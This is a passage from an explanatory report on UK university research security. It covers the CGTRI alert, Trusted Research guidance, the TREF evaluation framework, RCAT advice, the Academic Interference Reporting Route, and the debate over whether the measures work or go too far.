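|---|---|---|
| Asking the partner about its grants | Yes, if the partner answered fully and honestly | Very unlikely |
| Reading the acknowledgements in drafts and earlier papers | Yes, if the authors listed CGTRI | No |
| Searching online for CGTRI | Only by chance | Probably not before 30 September 2026, but easily since |
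| Asking RCAT | Possibly | Only if the security agencies had told RCAT and it could pass this on |

Trusted Research already included advice for academics to look into a partner's funding. The advice was sound, but a careful researcher could have followed it, found CGTRI's name and seen nothing wrong. Academics who dealt with CGTRI directly lacked information that MI5 held. Where CGTRI's money came through a Chinese university, some academics may never have asked who was paying. Following the guidance could have helped them.

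The subject of the research could also have been a warning. Covert communications and steganography have obvious uses in espionage, so a university could have questioned those projects closely without knowing anything about CGTRI. AI is a much weaker warning sign because so many harmless projects use it.

Open sources also have limits when a partner wants to conceal something. *One Network, Two Systems*, a ukctransparency report that predates the alert, presents evidence that defence work and affiliations had disappeared from the profiles of academics in China. A search may therefore find nothing because someone has removed the information.

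Since the alert, anyone can check for CGTRI by name, but this will not find another front organisation, or CGTRI itself under a new name. A researcher should therefore escalate if the partner cannot explain who controls an unfamiliar funder and why that funder wants the work. Universities may get no public warning about the next obscure institute. When an MP asked about state control of Chinese and Hong Kong universities, a Foreign Office minister gave no assessment and replied on 24 November that the government does not usually discuss a foreign institution's links (UK Parliament's *China and Hong Kong* (2026)). Universities can still ask RCAT in private.

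## How universities put the guidance into practice

Universities need a procedure for applying Trusted Research, because a researcher who finds an unfamiliar funder needs to know whom to tell, and that person needs the authority to stop the project. According to UKRI's *Trusted research and innovation*, the UK's main public research funder has required due diligence on collaborations in its grant terms since 2021. In April 2024 it added two conditions on trusted research and made clear that grant holders must comply with export controls, the National Security and Investment Act and ATAS. A university that ignores the guidance may therefore break the terms of a grant.

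### The evaluation framework

The NPSA and the NCSC developed the Trusted Research Evaluation Framework (TREF) with universities and released it in April 2024. A university uses it to assess its own research security in the seven areas listed in NPSA's *Trusted Research Evaluation Framework* (2024). The examples in the table are illustrations, not the NPSA's wording.

| Area | Weak practice | Mature practice |
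|---|---|---|
| Senior endorsement and governance | Nobody senior is responsible | A named senior manager is responsible and sees the difficult cases |
| Communications | One web page that few staff read | Regular messages suited to each department |
| Training | An optional online course | Compulsory training for people in high-risk fields |
| Institutional risk and collaboration | Each department keeps its own list of partners | The university can search all its partnerships and reviews the risky ones |
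| People, processes and guidance | The answer depends on who opens the email | Trained staff follow a written route for escalating cases |
| Data and devices | Visitors get ordinary network accounts | Access matches the project and ends with it |
| Impact evaluation | The university counts how many people it has trained | The university tests whether its checks find problems |

Training is one area where a university might progress in stages. It might start by linking to Trusted Research on its website, where only people who are already worried will read it. An optional course reaches a few more. The next stage is to make training compulsory for academics in high-risk areas, as the Russell Group says its members have done. Some go further. Ben Moore of the Russell Group told MPs in June 2026 that universities were putting mandatory training into monthly departmental meetings, to remind staff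 how to identify a risk and what to do about it (the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)). At the most developed stage, the university would check whether the training had worked, for example by comparing how many collaborations academics reported before starting them with how many it discovered later.

Each university assesses itself, so two with the same practices may rate themselves differently. Anyone judging a university's claims should ask to see how it handled real cases.

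### Who checks and who decides

The University of Manchester, whose sensor licence ministers blocked in 2022, launched a Research Security Hub in January 2026 (Thakkar, 2026, *Why research security matters more than ever*). The hub advises researchers in all faculties, according to the higher education company QS. Sir Peter Mathieson, principal of the University of Edinburgh, became the lead on international security for both the Russell Group and Universities UK about five years ago. He told the same committee in April 2026 that he had not applied for the role or felt particularly well qualified for it.

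Moore described to MPs how universities usually handle a case. Specialist staff do the due diligence, using software and, in some universities, searching the Chinese internet for military links. If they suspect a military link or a dual use, they can ask RCAT or the security services for information. Most universities now also have a China or international risk group. When the specialists think a proposal is risky, they escalate it to senior management, who weigh the scientific benefit against possible military use, the university's values, intellectual property theft and the risk to individuals. Moore acknowledged that this judgement is subjective.

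In the hypothetical drone case described earlier, the research office would find the laboratory head's air force post and report it to the risk group. A senior manager would then decide whether to continue. The computer vision group would supply the technical facts but would not approve its own project.

Moore wrote in Research Professional News that some Russell Group universities had rejected large partnership offers and donations on security grounds, and had ended some programmes early after receiving new intelligence.

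All this depends on someone telling the university about the project. Sam Dunning of UK-China Transparency, a research charity, told MPs that formal partnerships, with money and a signed agreement, go through RCAT, but that academics also work informally with colleagues in China. Dunning had a list of recent papers on subjects such as coordinating drone swarms, each with one author at a British institution and another at a Chinese defence institution, and said such papers were "very easy to find". Christopher Smith of UKRI said institutions find it hardest to know who is talking to whom when an idea is at an early stage. Moore agreed that collaboration without university oversight was a "massive risk", and said closing this gap had been one of universities' main priorities for three years.

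A university could search its own staff's publications for co-authors at defence institutions. This would find joint work only after publication, but it would show which departments the training had not reached.

### Help from RCAT and the reporting route

The government set up the Research Collaboration Advice Team (RCAT) in 2021, and its advisers began working with universities in March 2022. By March 2026 it had 19 staff, including 13 advisers based in Birmingham, Cardiff, Edinburgh, London and Salford, according to RCAT's *Research Collaboration Advice Team* (2026). The team had worked with more than 155 institutions in over 3,800 engagements, including more than 500 cases. That is an average of about 25 engagements and three cases per institution over four years, so universities must be settling most questions themselves.

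AI is among the topics RCAT advises on most, along with advanced materials, communications, synthetic biology, robotics and quantum technology. The five most common issues are export control, the National Security and Investment Act, universities' own governance and policies, "specific queries" and "other".

Researchers normally approach RCAT through their institution's nominated contact. RCAT advises anyone who does not know who that is to ask their research office. RCAT can explain the rules and suggest safeguards, but the university makes the decision.

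Since 9 February 2026, senior university leaders have had a separate channel, the Academic Interference Reporting Route, for reporting pressure from foreign states directly to the government, including the security services. If a foreign official told a lecturer to drop a research topic, the lecturer would therefore tell the university, and a senior leader would make the report. The UK government said the route would help it respond faster to individual concerns and understand the overall threat better. The route is part of a £3 million package, and the Department for Education also promised to consult universities on a new advisory service. The department and the NPSA wrote accompanying guidance for staff and students, according to Research Information's *UK issues guidance to counter foreign interference risks in higher education*.

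Some cases may need both RCAT and the reporting route. For example, if a research partner with military links demands that a paper leave out a politically awkward result, the university can ask RCAT about the partnership and report the demand.

### What happened to the 2024 proposals

In April 2024 the UK government promised to consult that summer on six kinds of measure. The Conservatives lost the general election in July, and the consultation does not appear to have taken place, though some of the ideas have survived in other forms.

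| Proposal in April 2024 | Apparent position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Security clearance for key university staff | No public sign of a scheme |
| Funding for research security in universities | No dedicated fund; the Russell Group asked for one again in 2026 |
| A professional standard for research security staff | No published standard |
| A bigger role and more resources for RCAT | Partly done; RCAT has grown and plans to develop its service |
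| Better reporting of where money comes from | No general system; FIRS covers only some arrangements with foreign powers |
| Evaluation of existing measures | No full evaluation; the Russell Group asked for one in 2026 |

Moore wrote that the Russell Group had wanted security clearances for some time so that the government could share classified information safely, and that a similar approach in the United States had helped universities act quickly. Clearances might have let MI5 warn a few people in each university about CGTRI before it was ready to tell everyone. But a cleared officer may have trouble persuading colleagues to accept a refusal without being able to give them the reason.

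Research security staff have begun to organise. The Higher Education Research Security Association is planning a shared security hub for UK institutions with the company Digital Science, according to UKSG's *Digital Science partners with HERSA to build security, integrity and trust* (2026). The University of Stirling's *Report recommends new resource for researchers involved in international collaborations* describes an earlier proposal for a shared due diligence system. Sharing due diligence would mean that universities need not each research the same laboratory, but it would also spread any mistakes. Neither project would set a professional standard for what a research security officer should know.

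### Evidence that it works

A survey by the Association of Research Managers and Administrators found that 84% of responding institutions had begun to change their processes in response to Trusted Research. The NPSA and the government both quoted this figure in April 2024 without saying how many institutions took part or how the association chose them. If the most engaged universities were the most likely to respond, the share across all universities would be lower. "Begun to change" could also mean anything from adding a paragraph to a website to setting up a full risk committee. Even an accurate count of universities changing their processes would not show whether the changes made them harder to exploit.

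In 2023 and again in summer 2025, RCAT surveyed institutions it already worked with. It reported that the sector's confidence had increased and that more institutions had formal policies. These results are also self-assessments, and confidence is especially hard to interpret because a university that has just discovered a serious problem may feel less confident than one that hasn't looked.

Dunning, who is generally a critic, gave more direct evidence, telling MPs that British universities such as Manchester and Imperial no longer take part in multimillion-pound programmes in which the Chinese partner is the military. This is a significant change in what universities do, although export controls and the other new laws probably explain much of it. The change is also consistent with the problem having moved to informal work.

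A University of Manchester study by Andrew James, Cornelia Lawson and Xiuqin Li is the most detailed attempt to find out how academics have responded. The university's *Building resilience in international research collaboration* describes a seven-month project funded by UKRI and supported by Universities UK International. The team planned to use publication data to identify UK academics with international collaborators, survey many of them about their awareness and concerns, and then interview some in depth.

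The study reported in September 2026 that tighter security measures can have a "chilling effect" on collaboration and that academics were critical of them, according to Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has ‘chilling effect’ on collaboration* (2026). A chilling effect means that people avoid something permitted because they fear trouble or find the rules too much effort. This would be a real loss if academics gave up harmless projects, but if some of the projects were dangerous, the measures would have worked as intended. It is hard to tell from academics' own accounts which kind they gave up. The study may also have missed people who were put off before they had published anything with a foreign partner, because it selected participants through their publications.

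In a related paper, the Manchester researchers studied when academics adopt security practices and change how they collaborate. They found that raising awareness and involving academics' peers were key to making the practices last, according to a seminar notice, TransforM's *Understanding Academic Responses to Research Security* (2026). This suggests that a respected professor who explains to colleagues why a project was refused may influence them more than further emails from the research office.

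### Objections and replies

Universities have complained for years that they do not know exactly what the government wants them to protect. The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI, 2022) argued that they lacked both a clear sense of what ministers meant by "national security" and intelligence they could use. It added that security concerns now reach many more disciplines and that more countries have advanced science. RCAT started advising universities the month after HEPI published this, so they now at least have someone to ask. Moore told MPs that most decisions are still made case by case, with no fixed red lines around technologies such as AI. This is reasonable because a ban broad enough to cover every dangerous use of AI would also stop a great deal of medical and environmental research, but it means researchers often cannot predict the decision.

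In its 2026 submission to MPs, the Russell Group says the accumulated rules are deterring some academics from working with China regardless of the risk, and asks the government to let recent changes such as FIRS settle before adding more. The usual reply, that the measures affect only a small proportion of research, is not very reassuring to a researcher who must go through the forms to find out whether a project is affected. A short first check to clear low-risk work would help more.

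Delay can end a project that the government would have approved. Moore described research, sponsored by large British companies, that depended on two Chinese PhD students, apparently the only people in the world who could contribute. The government took more than six months to decide whether the university could recruit them, and the industrial partner withdrew. Moore said universities didn't mind a quick refusal based on evidence. Moore believed the government was short of scientific experts who could make these decisions. A deadline alone would not solve that, because officials without the right expertise might refuse more often.

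Security also costs money that many universities do not have. The Russell Group cites a forecast that 45% of universities in England would be in deficit in 2025-26, and wants a ringfenced fund like one in Canada. Mathieson told MPs that about 40% of Edinburgh's students came from outside the UK and around half of those were Chinese. Early in the pandemic Edinburgh calculated that it could survive for about four years without international students, but Mathieson said the figure would now be "much less". Universities that depend on this income can rightly argue that they cannot afford more checks, and the government can rightly answer that this dependence is itself a risk because it gives a foreign state a means of pressure. A university in deficit cannot easily fix either problem alone.

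Universities also want to know why the government blocks a project. Moore said that star academics who bring in millions of pounds ask for real examples of things going wrong, but that the available cases were anonymous or hypothetical, and some were American. The Russell Group wants the government to declassify more examples and RCAT to give more detailed advice. Officials may have to withhold an explanation that would expose an intelligence source or unfairly damage a named person. MI5 has since met part of the request by giving a real name in the CGTRI alert, but it did not publish its evidence.

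Staff may also treat Chinese researchers as suspects. ATAS depends partly on nationality, and Dunning told MPs that the people behind the informal papers tended to be Chinese nationals, although they could equally be British. According to Dunning's figures, Chinese postgraduates in science and engineering outnumber British ones across five leading universities, so treating nationality as a warning sign there would be nearly useless as well as unfair. We have little evidence of how common such suspicion is in Britain, and neither RCAT's published figures nor the 84% survey shows whether Chinese researchers face more checks or refusals. Universities can reduce the risk by asking everyone the same questions about employers, funders and military obligations, and recording the reason for each refusal.

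### The case for stronger measures

Others think the system is still too weak. *How the UK should protect its science and tech research* (2026), from the international affairs think tank Chatham House, argues for "a more systemic approach", because the openness that helps British universities also exposes their knowledge and expertise to theft or misuse. The CGTRI case supports this, since each university might have seen only one or two harmless-looking projects, and only someone looking across the whole sector could have seen that more than 100 academics were involved.

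A guest commentary for the defence think tank RUSI in December 2025 argued that the government needs to do more if it is right about the scale of the threat. The problem, according to the commentary, is that most academics are satisfied with how they manage security, and warnings without powerful, recent examples do not persuade them. It also raised concerns about large research security bureaucracies, since many of the teams sit in parts of the university that are used to checking compliance. This concern is similar to the universities' own complaint about paperwork.

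The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended in November 2026 that the government put more resources into research security to prevent the transfer of sensitive technology and data to China. It also wanted ministers to specify which economic dealings with China are prohibited, which need safeguards and which are fully permitted. The call for more resources overlaps with what the Russell Group wants, but universities may be less supportive of the prohibitions, depending on what they cover.

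The government has promised a Research Security Strategy that might settle some of this. Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, told Parliament in November 2025 that the strategy would present a single, coordinated government view for the first time and would be published "when it is complete" (Narayan (2025), in *Research*). It was still forthcoming in late September 2026 and does not appear to have been published by early December. A reorganisation that moved science into a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade may have contributed to the delay. The department's science minister, Chris McDonald, has promised both to cut bureaucracy and to keep more of the benefits of research in the UK (Salmon (2026), in *Chris McDonald sets out the government’s innovation priorities*). Those aims may conflict if keeping the benefits in the UK means checking more foreign deals.
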